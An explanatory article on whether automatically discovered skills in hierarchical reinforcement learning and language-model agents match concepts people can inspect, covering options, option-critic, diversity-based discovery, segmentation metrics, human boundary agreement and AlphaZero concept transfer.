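# Do automatically discovered skills match concepts people can inspect?

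## What a discovered skill is and where it comes from

In artificial intelligence, a skill is a reusable piece of behaviour that lasts longer than a single action. Opening a door is a skill, and so is a stored procedure for filing an expense claim. Programmers have long written skills by hand. In skill discovery, a learning system tries to find them itself by dividing its own behaviour, or recordings of another agent's, into pieces worth keeping. Most of this work belongs to hierarchical reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents make decisions at more than one timescale, but agents built on language models now also write their own skills as text and code.

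When a skill is discovered automatically, there is no author who already knows what it is for, so somebody has to find out. The question is whether these skills match concepts that a person would recognise, and whether a person could then use them to understand and oversee the system.

### Thirty-three steps to a stone pickaxe

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, use a descendant of Crafter called Craftax. They simplify it by removing monsters and hunger and showing the whole map of 32 by 32 cells. One of their tasks is to make a stone pickaxe. Breaking a tree yields one piece of wood. Two pieces make a workbench, and a third, used at the bench, makes a wooden pickaxe. The player needs the wooden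 pickaxe to mine stone, and one stone plus one more piece of wood makes the stone pickaxe.

The agent is the program that plays the game. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, which here means the map, the agent's position and what it carries. A primitive action is the smallest step the agent can take. This version of the game has sixteen: four moves, a command that breaks whatever is in front of the agent, four ways of placing an object, five of crafting a tool, sleeping and waiting. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

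Reward is a number that the environment returns after every action. In each run, Crafter gives +1 the first time the player unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood. A sparser scheme would give +1 only for making a stone pickaxe. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

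In the demonstrations that Harvey and colleagues generated with a planning program, runs with the skills in fixed order took about 33 steps on average, and the shortest took 17. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.03 at the start of a run if it comes on the thirty-third step, and about 0.19 if it comes on the seventeenth. The sparse scheme therefore favours speed, but nothing in it refers to wood, benches or stone.

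A person watching the same run would say that the player got wood, built a bench, made a wooden pickaxe, mined stone and made a stone pickaxe, rather than list all 33 actions. Harvey and colleagues hoped their method would find these five skills.

### One call of an option

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the standard formal definition of such a unit in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call it an option and define it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The start set I contains the states in which the agent may begin the option. The policy π selects actions while the option runs. The termination function β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In their example of opening a door, the start set contains states with a door present, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination function ends the option when the door is open.

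The start set of an option for collecting wood could be every state in which the agent holds fewer than two pieces and can reach a tree. β could be 1 once the agent holds two pieces or can reach no tree, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent holds nothing and a tree stands three cells to its right. A high-level policy, which chooses among options much as an ordinary policy chooses among actions, picks "collect wood". The option's policy π then chooses each action. The agent moves right, and β is 0 in the new state, so the option continues. The agent moves right again and breaks the tree, which gives it one piece of wood and leaves β at 0. Another tree stands two cells up, so the agent moves up once and breaks that one too. After these five actions the agent holds two pieces, so β is 1, the option stops, and control returns to the high-level policy.

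The high-level policy can learn from this call while knowing almost nothing about it. In the basic learning rule, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of how much reward follows from starting option o in state s, and corrects it after each call:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here r is the discounted reward collected during the call, k is the length of the call (five in the example), s′ is the state where it ended, o′ ranges over the options available in that state, and α sets the size of the correction. The rule works equally well for an option that gathers wood and one that wanders along the edge of the map, if the reward is the same.

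A hand-written β is usually 0 or 1, while learned ones take values in between. A β of 0.25 in every state produces an option that lasts four steps on average, whatever the agent is doing. The framework also sets no minimum length. Sutton and colleagues count a primitive action as an option whose β is 1 everywhere. An option can therefore meet the formal definition without being a unit that anyone would think worth naming.

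The formalism does give an observer context. An agent standing between a tree and a rock face turns one way while collecting wood and the other way while mining stone. To predict the turn, an observer must know which option is running as well as the state.

Sutton and colleagues tested their options on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, which later researchers reused many times. They wrote eight options by hand, two for each room, each leading to one of the room's exits. They then ran a planning procedure that works outward from the goal, estimating the value of every cell. With primitive actions alone, accurate values spread by one cell per sweep. With the hallway options, and the goal in a hallway, two sweeps covered the whole grid. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner also needed primitive actions because the hallway options alone could never solve the task,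 so options that suit one goal may not suit another.

### Skills, subgoals and plans

In the four rooms, a person had decided that hallways mattered. Sutton and colleagues also showed that an agent can learn each option's policy if somebody assigns a value of 1 to the target hallway and 0 to the room's other exits. These values make the hallway a subgoal, an intermediate state or result that a skill is meant to reach. They left open where subgoals should come from, and much of the research on discovery addresses that question.

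A subgoal differs from the skill that reaches it. For example, holding two pieces of wood is a subgoal, and walking to trees and breaking them is a skill that reaches it. Several skills can serve the same subgoal, e.g. one might fell the nearest tree and another the tree closest to the rocks. Some skills have no subgoal because, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, their overview of the field, the definition of an option does not require it to pursue any objective. A plan is an arrangement of skills for one occasion. With the option above, the plan for a stone pickaxe is to collect wood, build the bench, collect wood again, make the wooden pickaxe, mine stone, and make the stone pickaxe. The agent may never need that sequence again, but it can use "collect wood" in the next task.

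These distinctions matter for checking a match, because a system might find the right subgoals but reach them in unexpected ways, or it might have recognisable skills but combine them oddly.

### Skills chosen by a number, and skills written as text

Many systems drop part of the triple. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) trains a single policy network that takes two inputs, the state and a code z that selects the skill. Training draws a code at random at the start of each run and keeps it until the end, so there is effectively no start set and no learned termination function. In the pickaxe game, the policy might walk towards water when given code 3 and circle a tree when given code 7. A person has to run the policy and watch to learn what each code does, because the code is only a label for telling one behaviour from another.

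Klissarov and colleagues list the kinds of code researchers have used to identify an option: an index in a list, a point in a continuous space where neighbouring points give similar behaviour, a goal, a program, or a phrase in ordinary language. They also note that the field uses the word "skill" loosely, sometimes for the behaviour and sometimes for the code that selects it. Below, "skill" means the behaviour.

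In language-model agents, skills are normally programs or phrases. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) presents Crafter to a language model through a prompt that lists each valid action with a short description, such as that a stone pickaxe requires a nearby table, wood, and stone. Such an agent can store "collect wood" as a short program or as written instructions.

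*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such skills, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy, a termination condition and a callable interface. The first three correspond to Sutton's triple. The added interface contains the skill's name, its inputs and what it returns. A skill defined this way therefore has a human-readable label, but whoever calls it still has to trust that the label fits the procedure.

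### Six signals that produce skills

Klissarov and colleagues define option discovery as the problem of constructing a set of options and specifying all three parts of each. Methods differ in the signal that guides the construction.

The most obvious signal is the task's reward. In *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016), the designer chooses only the number of options, and training adjusts each option's policy and termination function to increase the expected return.

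Other methods do not use reward. They use the task's network of states, in which two states are joined if an action leads from one to the other. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, compute the main directions in which this network extends and build options that travel along them. In the four rooms, the fifth option is the first to stop at a doorway, though a person might well have named the doorways first.

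Eysenbach and colleagues use a diversity objective, in which a second network, the discriminator, predicts from a state which code z produced it. The agent's reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator assigns to the true code and p is the probability of drawing that code. With ten equally likely codes, a confident correct prediction gives a reward of log 10, about 2.3, and a prediction at chance level gives zero. *VendiRL* (2025), a later framework, explains that the discriminator can succeed only if different skills take the agent to distinct regions of the features it observes. Two skills that have the agent stand in different corners of the map meet this condition as well as two that have it fell trees and mine rock. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to tell skills apart without making them meaningfully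 different, and they reward random action within each skill to push the skills further from one another.

Skills can also be discovered from recorded behaviour. Harvey and colleagues take recordings that contain images but no actions or rewards, and assign each frame one of a limited number of labels. Their method encourages similar frames to share a label and penalises rapid label changes between neighbouring frames. They then use recordings that include actions to train a policy and rules for starting and stopping for each label, which turns the labels into options.

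In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) first train a network to predict the actions of agents whose goals are not in the data. They then freeze it and train a second network to modify the first network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The second network applies one modification for a stretch of time and learns when to switch to another. Each modification acts as a skill. The training signal is still mainly the accuracy of action prediction, with no reward or subgoal labels.

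Finally, a language model can write the skill. Jiang and colleagues describe how this works in Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. The system proposes increasingly difficult tasks, and when the agent judges that it has completed a new one, its solution becomes a candidate for the skill library.

None of these signals measures whether a person would recognise the result, but human ideas of what counts as a skill can still influence it. Hafner chose and named the achievements that Crafter rewards. Harvey and colleagues set the maximum number of skills their method looks for, and a language model learned its words from people. When a discovered skill matches a human one, the set-up may be part of the reason.

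### Why people expected to be able to read them

People hoped for readable skills before most of these methods existed, and the hope is reasonable because people describe what they do in layers. Sutton and colleagues open with a traveller who decides on a journey, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to take a taxi, down to the muscle movements that lift the telephone. Harvey and colleagues start from research on human planning, which finds that people reason about goals and sub-tasks. If an agent's behaviour also divides into layers, the upper layers might resemble the ones people describe.

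Logs of low-level actions are also long. Harvey and colleagues collected runs in the full game of Minecraft that end once the agent has two blocks of stone, which took 786 steps of keyboard and mouse input on average. Few supervisors would read such a log or learn much from it, but they could read "mined a log, crafted planks, built a table" in seconds. Klissarov and colleagues make the same case for a robot, arguing that an observer learns little from the forces at its joints but can follow "reach the stairs" and correct it if necessary.

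They add, however, that only some hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret. A run summarised as "3, 1, 3, 4, 2, 5" is as short as the six-part plan for the pickaxe, but a supervisor can't interpret it until somebody has established what the skill behind each number does and that it does the same thing each time. Abstraction can also hide important details.

Auditors of these skills must therefore first decide what counts as a match, since two labellings of the same run can agree in one respect and differ in another. They then need different checks for options trained on reward, map-based subgoals, diverse skills, segmented recordings, structures inside networks, and the subtasks and libraries that language models write. A skill that passes its check may still have a misleading name, so names need a separate test. After these tests, auditors can ask which skills could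 serve as handles, meaning units through which a person can inspect, approve, block or change behaviour with predictable results.

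## Decide what would count as a match

A researcher who calls a discovered skill interpretable may be making any of five claims.

1. Boundaries: the skill starts and stops where people watching the same behaviour would say that one activity ends and another begins.
2. Consistency: the skill's label means the same thing in every run.
3. Prediction: a person who knows the skill's name, and knows that the skill is running, can predict what the agent will do next.
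4. Control: starting, blocking or altering the skill changes the agent's behaviour in the way a person would expect from the name.
5. Reuse: the agent calls on the skill in more than one situation and would act differently without it.

Evidence for one claim is some evidence for the others, since nobody can predict much from a label whose meaning changes. But any one of them can be true while the others are false, so an auditor has to test them separately.

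### Each claim can hold alone

Suppose people watch two ten-step runs of the pickaxe game and label each as five steps of "wood" followed by five steps of "stone". An algorithm labels the first run 1111122222 and the second 2222211111. It splits both runs where the people did, but label 1 covers wood in the first run and stone in the second. A supervisor who learned the labels from the first run would misread every step of the second. The labels also describe a recording, so changing one doesn't affect the agent, which may contain no unit that corresponds to either label.

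An algorithm can be consistent just by counting steps. It could label steps 1 to 10 of every run "A", steps 11 to 20 "B", and so on. Each label would always mean the same thing, but the boundaries would fall in the middle of whatever the agent was doing, and the labels wouldn't help anyone predict what it would do next.

Skill labels can predict what an agent will do even if their meanings change between runs, as long as someone supplies a new key for each run. A supervisor with the right key can read 2222211111 perfectly well. Labels can also predict behavior without controlling it. For example, if a warning light comes on whenever the agent is close to a tree, a person who sees the light can usually predict correctly that the agent will collect wood, but unplugging the light won't stop the agent from cutting down the tree.

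A skill code can also let an operator control an agent without helping to predict its behavior. For example, setting the code to 7 might always send the agent to water, even though the agent's own high-level policy never picks 7. The operator could then reliably send the agent to water, but knowing what code 7 does wouldn't help explain the agent's ordinary runs.

An agent might reuse a skill that no short name describes. For example, it might depend in every task on a jumble of movements that happens to leave it well placed for whatever follows, and it would perform worse without them. Harvey and colleagues look for signs of reuse by arranging each run's labels into a tree, with recurring sequences of skills as branches, and counting how many different trees the whole dataset needs. A low count shows that the same routines recur in the recordings. To show that an agent relies on a routine,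 however, researchers have to remove it and see what changes, as they have done with language agents.

In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) trained an agent on Ninja, a game in which the player jumps between ledges towards a mushroom at the far right. Their method sorts the network's internal states into eight clusters and treats each stretch that the agent spends in one cluster as a skill. Fifteen people watched clips grouped by cluster, each person covering two of three games, and rated three statements from 1 to 5. For Ninja, the average rating was 4.3 for the statement that each cluster's clips consistently show the same skill, 4.2 for the statement that the clips match the written description, and 4.2 for the statement that the skills help in understanding the AI's decisions.

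One Ninja cluster is described as moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom. Zhang and colleagues found that the right-hand wall triggers this behaviour, whether or not there is a mushroom. In one run, with the wall in view but not the mushroom, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time without leaving the cluster. They also report that a second Ninja cluster has two different meanings. People rated the descriptions a good fit for clips they had watched, but a supervisor who relied on the first cluster's description to predict the run without a mushroom would have been wrong.

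### Scoring the overlap

Researchers usually test the first two claims by comparing the algorithm's labels with human labels. Harvey and colleagues use three standard measures.

Frame accuracy is the share of time steps at which the two labels agree.

The auditor computes intersection over union (IoU) for each label, then averages the results. A label's IoU is the number of steps where both sides assign it, divided by the number where at least one side does.

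Segment F1 compares whole stretches. A stretch found by the algorithm counts as correct if its IoU with a human stretch of the same label exceeds 50%. If P is the share of the algorithm's stretches that are correct and R is the share of human stretches that it found, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Before using any of these, the auditor must translate the algorithm's numbers into human words. The usual tool is the Hungarian method, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the most agreement. The auditor can apply it to each run separately or once to the whole dataset, which is called global matching, and the choice matters a great deal.

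With per-run matching, 1 means wood in the first run of the example and stone in the second, so every step agrees and all three measures are 100%.

With global matching, 1 must mean the same thing throughout. If 1 is wood, all ten steps of the first run agree and none of the second run's do, which gives a frame accuracy of 10/20, or 50%. Pairing 1 with stone gives the same result. Across both runs, people label ten steps "wood" and the algorithm labels ten steps 1, but only five steps belong to both groups, so

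IoU(wood) = 5 / (10 + 10 − 5) = 1/3

and the same sum gives 1/3 for stone. Two of the four stretches match, so segment F1 is 50%. IoU is lower than frame accuracy because a confusion counts twice, once as a step missing from the right label and once as an extra step under the wrong one. The 50% is no achievement either, since a supervisor who ignored the algorithm and guessed "wood" at every step would do equally well.

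The measures can also disagree when the translation is not in doubt. If a run has nine steps of walking and one of crafting, and an algorithm labels all ten as walking, its frame accuracy is 90%, although it has missed the only event of interest. IoU is 9/10 for walking and 0 for crafting, which averages to 45%. In another run, people label all ten steps "wood", and the algorithm agrees except at the sixth step. Frame accuracy is again 90%, but the stray label splits the stretch into pieces of five, one and four steps. None of them overlaps the human stretch by more than half, so segment F1 is zero.

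Harvey and colleagues prioritize global IoU because they want skills that mean the same thing across runs. They point out that two earlier methods reported only whether cuts fell within one step of the correct place, a test on which the swapped labels would score perfectly. But global matching can penalize labels that a person might easily understand. An algorithm that separates felling a tree from the left and felling one from the right will lose points, because only one of its two labels can pair with "wood".

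### Where does an action begin?

All these scores treat the "human" labels as correct, but in many experiments no human labelled anything. Harvey and colleagues compute their "ground truth" with a program that detects changes in the player's inventory and reads the game's interaction log. They describe these labels as annotations derived from knowledge of the game rather than universal truths.

An inventory records when wood arrives but not when the player began to collect it, so someone has to decide how to label the walk to the tree. The labels for the stone pickaxe task in Craftax have no category for walking, so those steps must count as part of another skill. In Minecraft, the same researchers use a separate label for walking.

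They also had to decide how finely to divide the game. One set of Minecraft labels has 44 skills, including a separate one for planks from each kind of tree. A second set merges these into 14 broader categories and puts picking dandelions and cutting sugar cane under "mined grass". On the same recordings, their method's global IoU is 12% with the first set and 33% with the second.

Using human annotators would not remove the problem, because they disagree too. In *Trespassing the Boundaries* (2017), Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues examined three collections of first-person video used to train action-recognition systems. In one collection, "pour" includes picking up the container and putting it down again. In another, the labelled clip starts when there is already oil in the pan. Two clips of "cut pepper" from the same collection last 3 seconds and 80 seconds, because one shows a single slice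 being cut and the other shows the whole pepper being cut.

Moltisanti and colleagues gave annotators the name of an action and asked them to mark its start and end, collecting five annotations for each action. The average IoU between two annotators was 0.63. The annotators had been told the action, so they disagreed only about timing. A different group, who followed an explicit rule about the phases of an action, reached 0.83. An algorithm that scores 0.63 against one annotator may therefore be doing about as well as a second person would. This comparison is rough, because a dataset-wide score averages over labels rather than over single clips. Still, a score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same footage.

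People disagree more about when an action starts than about when it ends. In *A Goal Bias in Action*, Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2017) showed ten figure-skating trainers a silent video of Michelle Kwan's short programme at the 1998 Olympics. The trainers named each sequence they saw and marked its first and last frames, rewinding as often as they liked. All ten picked out the same six jumps and spins. The earliest and latest marks for the end of each of these six were 1.85 seconds apart on average, compared with 3.28 seconds for the start. For the double axel, one of the six, the marks for the start were spread over 3.8 seconds, although the jump lasted only 2.6 seconds on average.

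If this pattern holds outside skating, it is fairer to compare the boundaries people perceive with a discovered option's termination function than with its start set. Levine and colleagues link the result to earlier findings that people notice and remember the goal of an action better than its starting point.

Their second experiment shows that the choice of people who set the standard also matters. They asked 25 other skating professionals and 46 novices to press a key, as the video played, whenever one meaningful unit ended and another began. About 69% of the professionals' presses fell within the ranges that the ten trainers had marked as starts and ends. For novices the figure was 50%, or 55% if they had seen the video once before. Random presses would have scored 28%. So the novices saw much of the structure that the trainers saw, but an algorithm that reproduced the trainers' cuts would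 match novices' judgments less closely than professionals'.

Psychologists have used this key-press task with many kinds of film. They often measure agreement by dividing the film into one-second bins and correlating each viewer's presses with the proportion of all viewers who pressed in each bin, as in *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events*. In *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus*, agreement was 0.73 among 14 younger adults and 0.69 among 14 older ones, where 1 would be perfect.

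Agreement can be much higher. For *The semantic structure of events consistently influences episodic memory recall over time*, two researchers independently divided eight short films into events, looking for changes in place, time or topic. Their average F1 was 0.92, and the lowest was 0.71, when boundaries within a second of each other counted as the same. A change of scene is a clear signal, and the first researcher followed a stated rule. Much of an agent's behaviour is closer to skating than to a film with scene changes, because one movement flows into the next.

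### Concepts people have, can learn or cannot use

So far a match has meant agreement with units that people already recognise. That standard is too narrow for systems that are better than people at their task, because a skill might be new to everybody and still learnable by a person.

The best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many existing human chess concepts from its network with good accuracy, although it had never been trained on human games.

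Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the other kind. When AlphaZero considers a move it searches through many possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. The researchers represent a concept as a direction v in the network's activations, and they look for a direction that separates the preferred line from a rejected one:

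minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

z⁺ₜ denotes the activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ those t moves into the rejected line, and T the length of the line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, pushes most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. Because the condition must hold along the whole line, v captures something about a plan rather than a single position, so these concepts are closely related to skills.

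Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both of the researchers' filters. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games accounted for them no better than games between human grandmasters did.

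Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept and weren't told which puzzles belonged together.

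All four improved their scores, from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White gave up the queen, which would have been a losing move without that weakness.

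Of the five claims, this study tested prediction. The test was stricter than asking people whether a description fits, because the grandmasters had to find the program's move in positions they had not seen. But the evidence is thin, because the study had four participants, very few puzzles per concept and no comparison group who solved both sets without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, that the lesson may only have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, and that it is hard to tell what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. So people may be able to learn a machine's concept from examples even when nobody can name it, which would make it hard for a supervisor to write the concept into a report or a rule.

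Some concepts remain that people cannot use, but they are hard to identify, because people may fail to learn a concept only because it was taught poorly. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve are candidates, but four puzzles are too few to tell. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. This suggests that the network's later calculations do not follow familiar concepts, but it does not show that nobody could learn the unfamiliar ones.

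Whether a concept is usable also depends on who uses it. Schut and colleagues recruited only elite players because they suspected that only people at the limit of human chess knowledge could learn such concepts, and these players spent considerable time on each puzzle. Most supervisors will have less expertise and less time. An auditor who reports that people can understand a skill should state which people and how much teaching they needed.

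## Check whether options trained on reward are real units

Because option-critic learns its options from the task's reward, it is a direct test of whether reward alone produces units that people recognise. The reward need not refer to human concepts, so a match would not simply reflect hand-written subgoals.

### How training sets the stopping rule

Alongside the options and the high-level policy, Bacon and colleagues train a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each choice. They do not learn start sets, so any option may begin in any state. Each step of training runs as follows:

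1. The current option's policy picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state.
2. The critic updates its estimate of what that action is worth under that option.
3. Training makes the action more likely in that option's policy if the critic rates it above the option's average, and less likely if below.
4. Training adjusts the option's termination function in the new state.
5. If the option stops, the high-level policy picks again, nearly always taking the option with the highest estimated value.

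Step 4 depends on the option advantage:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′)

The critic supplies the Q values, and the maximum is over all the options, including o. The advantage is therefore zero if o is the best option and negative if it is not. It can never be positive. Training moves β in the opposite direction to the advantage, so a negative advantage makes stopping more likely and a zero advantage changes nothing. Nothing ever makes stopping less likely. (There is a small exception. Some versions subtract the average value of the high-level policy's picks instead of the maximum. If that policy sometimes picks at random, the best option then has a slightly positive advantage.)

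Suppose the current option is worth 5.0 in some state and the best option is worth 5.1, so the advantage is −0.1. If β starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.25, one update raises β to about 0.5016, and later updates can only raise it further. Noise in the critic's estimates can also produce a gap like this by chance. Bacon and colleagues expected options to become shorter in this way, since an agent can in theory behave optimally by choosing single actions.

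In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy called a deliberation cost. The agent incurs a penalty, η, when it stops an option, and the update adds η to the advantage. With η at 0.2, the −0.1 in the example becomes +0.1, and the same update lowers β to about 0.4984. Training now pushes an option to stop only if its value is more than 0.2 below the best option's.

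The fee controls how long options last but doesn't directly affect what they do. Its effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, the gap would be 1.0, the sum would be −0.8, and β would rise again.

### Options of one step and options that never end

Harb and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games. Without a penalty for switching options, the probability of an option ending at each step quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step.

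Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, measured the same problem in the four rooms. With plain option-critic, the average call of an option lasted 1.46 steps. On a typical trip to the goal, which took 26.6 steps, options stopped 17.1 times but changed only 7.4 times, because the high-level policy often picked the same option again. A path coloured by option would therefore show stretches about three steps long, roughly twice the length of a call.

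In the opposite collapse, one option takes over and never stops. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, show a path on which every state has the same colour. Less extreme cases also occur. Chunduru and Precup (2022), in *Attention Option-Critic*, give an example from the four rooms in which one of four options ran 88.12% of the time, another ran 11.88%, and the other two never ran. In either collapse the agent is effectively an ordinary one without skills, because it either chooses afresh at every step or follows a single policy throughout. (Controllers inside a network can collapse too, if researchers train them jointly with the network they steer.)

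A penalty can turn the first collapse into the second. Ammoura and colleagues tested a penalty that is high for short-lived options and shrinks as an option runs longer. The average option run rose to 27.3 steps, but the agent needed 68.7 steps to reach the goal instead of 26.6. Their own method sets the penalty to the amount by which the current option beats its best alternative, or to zero if it doesn't. With that method, options ran for an average of 3.0 steps and the agent reached the goal in 19.1. They caution that these results are not evidence that the options have distinct meanings.

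*The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) found that even with a deliberation cost, termination functions tended to settle at a constant 0 or a constant 1. Its method still uses reward to train the options' policies, but not the termination function. Instead, the method trains the termination function to make an option's final state predictable, by minimising that state's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An option that always ends in the same cell has an entropy of 0, and one that ends in any of four cells with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. The measure pools all starting points, so an option scores well only if it ends in the same place wherever it begins.

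In the four rooms, with a goal that moved among eight locations, this produced options that were likely to stop in small regions and unlikely to stop elsewhere. A supervisor could at least learn where such an option will return control. But the objective does not favor any single cell over another as a stopping point, and training tends to settle on cells that the agent visits often. In a planning test, the learned options did about as well as the better sets of options aimed at random cells. An option can therefore end predictably in a place that a person would not have chosen as a subgoal. Options built from the task's map have a similar problem, since their subgoals come from the shape of the map.

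### Options that people can read

Some options trained on reward look familiar. When Bacon and colleagues gave their agent four or eight options in the four rooms, the options were more likely to end near doorways, though the agent wasn't told that doorways mattered. Harb and colleagues found that adding a deliberation cost in Amidar, an Atari game played on a grid of paths, produced options that lasted a long time and ended at certain intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction.

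The clearest case is Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine. Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with only two options and found that one specialised in sequences that use the up button and the other in those that use the down button. They note that another group found similar options there with a quite different method. A person who knew which option was running could predict something about the submarine's next moves. However, "up" and "down" are close to the game's primitive actions, and a person couldn't tell from these labels whether the submarine was rising for air or to avoid an enemy.

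Chunduru and Precup got more readable options by adding terms to the training objective. Each option has its own attention mask, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each part of the observation the option receives. The added terms favor masks that differ from one another and, in the four rooms, masks that change smoothly along the agent's path. The four options then covered different areas and ran 19.5%, 34.3%, 8.1% and 38.1% of the time. In Seaquest, one of the two options seemed to focus on the fish and divers near the middle of the screen, and the other on the oxygen bar and on new objects arriving at the edges.

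The attention-based options were also more stable. Plain option-critic's options kept changing after the agent had mastered the task, so any names a supervisor gave them would soon have been outdated. When the researchers blocked a hallway, the attention-based options stayed in their areas and the agent recovered, while plain option-critic failed to recover in several runs.

The masks only partly explain the behaviour. In the four rooms, the researchers reported a probability of 0.17 that an option runs where its mask is almost zero. With eight options, usage became lopsided again, and some runs did not finish learning in the time allowed. The researchers also tried confining each option to one room, which a person might find the most natural division, and the agent learned more slowly than with plain option-critic. Dividing options in a way that looks tidy to an observer may therefore slow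 the agent's learning.

The examples from Amidar and Seaquest are the researchers' own interpretations of particular runs. They show that readable options can emerge, but not how often they do or whether other people would interpret them the same way. In Chunduru and Precup's work, the readable options were largely due to the added terms, since the masks lost their clear division when the weight on diversity was too low.

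### Better performance is weak evidence

Options can help an agent learn faster even if they aren't meaningful pieces of the task.

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four possible benefits of hierarchy. Hierarchy might make learning easier because decisions cover longer stretches of time, or because high-level actions are more meaningful than low-level ones. It might also improve exploration for either reason.

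The researchers tested these ideas on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot moves through mazes or pushes blocks. Ordinary agents, which have no hierarchy, made almost no progress on them. The researchers then trained an ordinary "shadow" agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the shadow agent should still have struggled. But in three of the four tasks it performed about as well as the hierarchical agent, as long as it learned from rewards summed over several steps, so most of the benefit had come from the experience the hierarchy collected. Exploration methods inspired by hierarchy, but without its layers, also made ordinary agents competitive.

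This shows that a hierarchy can improve results mainly by helping the agent gather better data. It doesn't show that the high-level actions were meaningless. In the goal-based systems that Nachum and colleagues studied most closely, each one was a position for the robot to reach, which a person can easily understand. The study covered only high-level actions of fixed length, so it leaves open how much a learned stopping rule might add.

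Performance is also weak evidence of whether options differ from one another. In some newer methods, the designer gives each option its own reward, and the high-level policy chooses how long each option runs, as *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) describes, so there is no termination function to collapse. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports a test of this approach on two tasks from MiniHack, a dungeon game. Each agent had two useful options, such as one for score and one for health. Adding four copies of each, for a total of ten options, made no significant difference to performance, so an auditor who looked only at the final score could not have told whether an agent had the copies.

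### Most states are stuck in a typical option

Bacon and colleagues' best-known result in the four rooms is that agents reach the goal faster when they have more options. To explain this, Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, kept the original settings and trained agents with one, two, four and eight options, using 350 random seeds for each condition. Their grid has only 103 cells besides the goal, so they could calculate exactly which actions are optimal in each cell. They varied how often the agent slips or jumps to a random place, and they used two rewards, the original one for reaching the goal and another that subtracts 1 for every step.

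The first test removed the options' duration by fixing β at 1 during training, so that every option stopped after one step and the high-level policy had to choose again. If the gains came from committing to a course of action, they should have disappeared. With the step charge, the average trip still fell from 963.2 steps with one option to 122.5 with eight. With learned stopping, it fell from 962.5 to 117.4, and the difference between the two kinds of agent was within the margin of error at every number of options.

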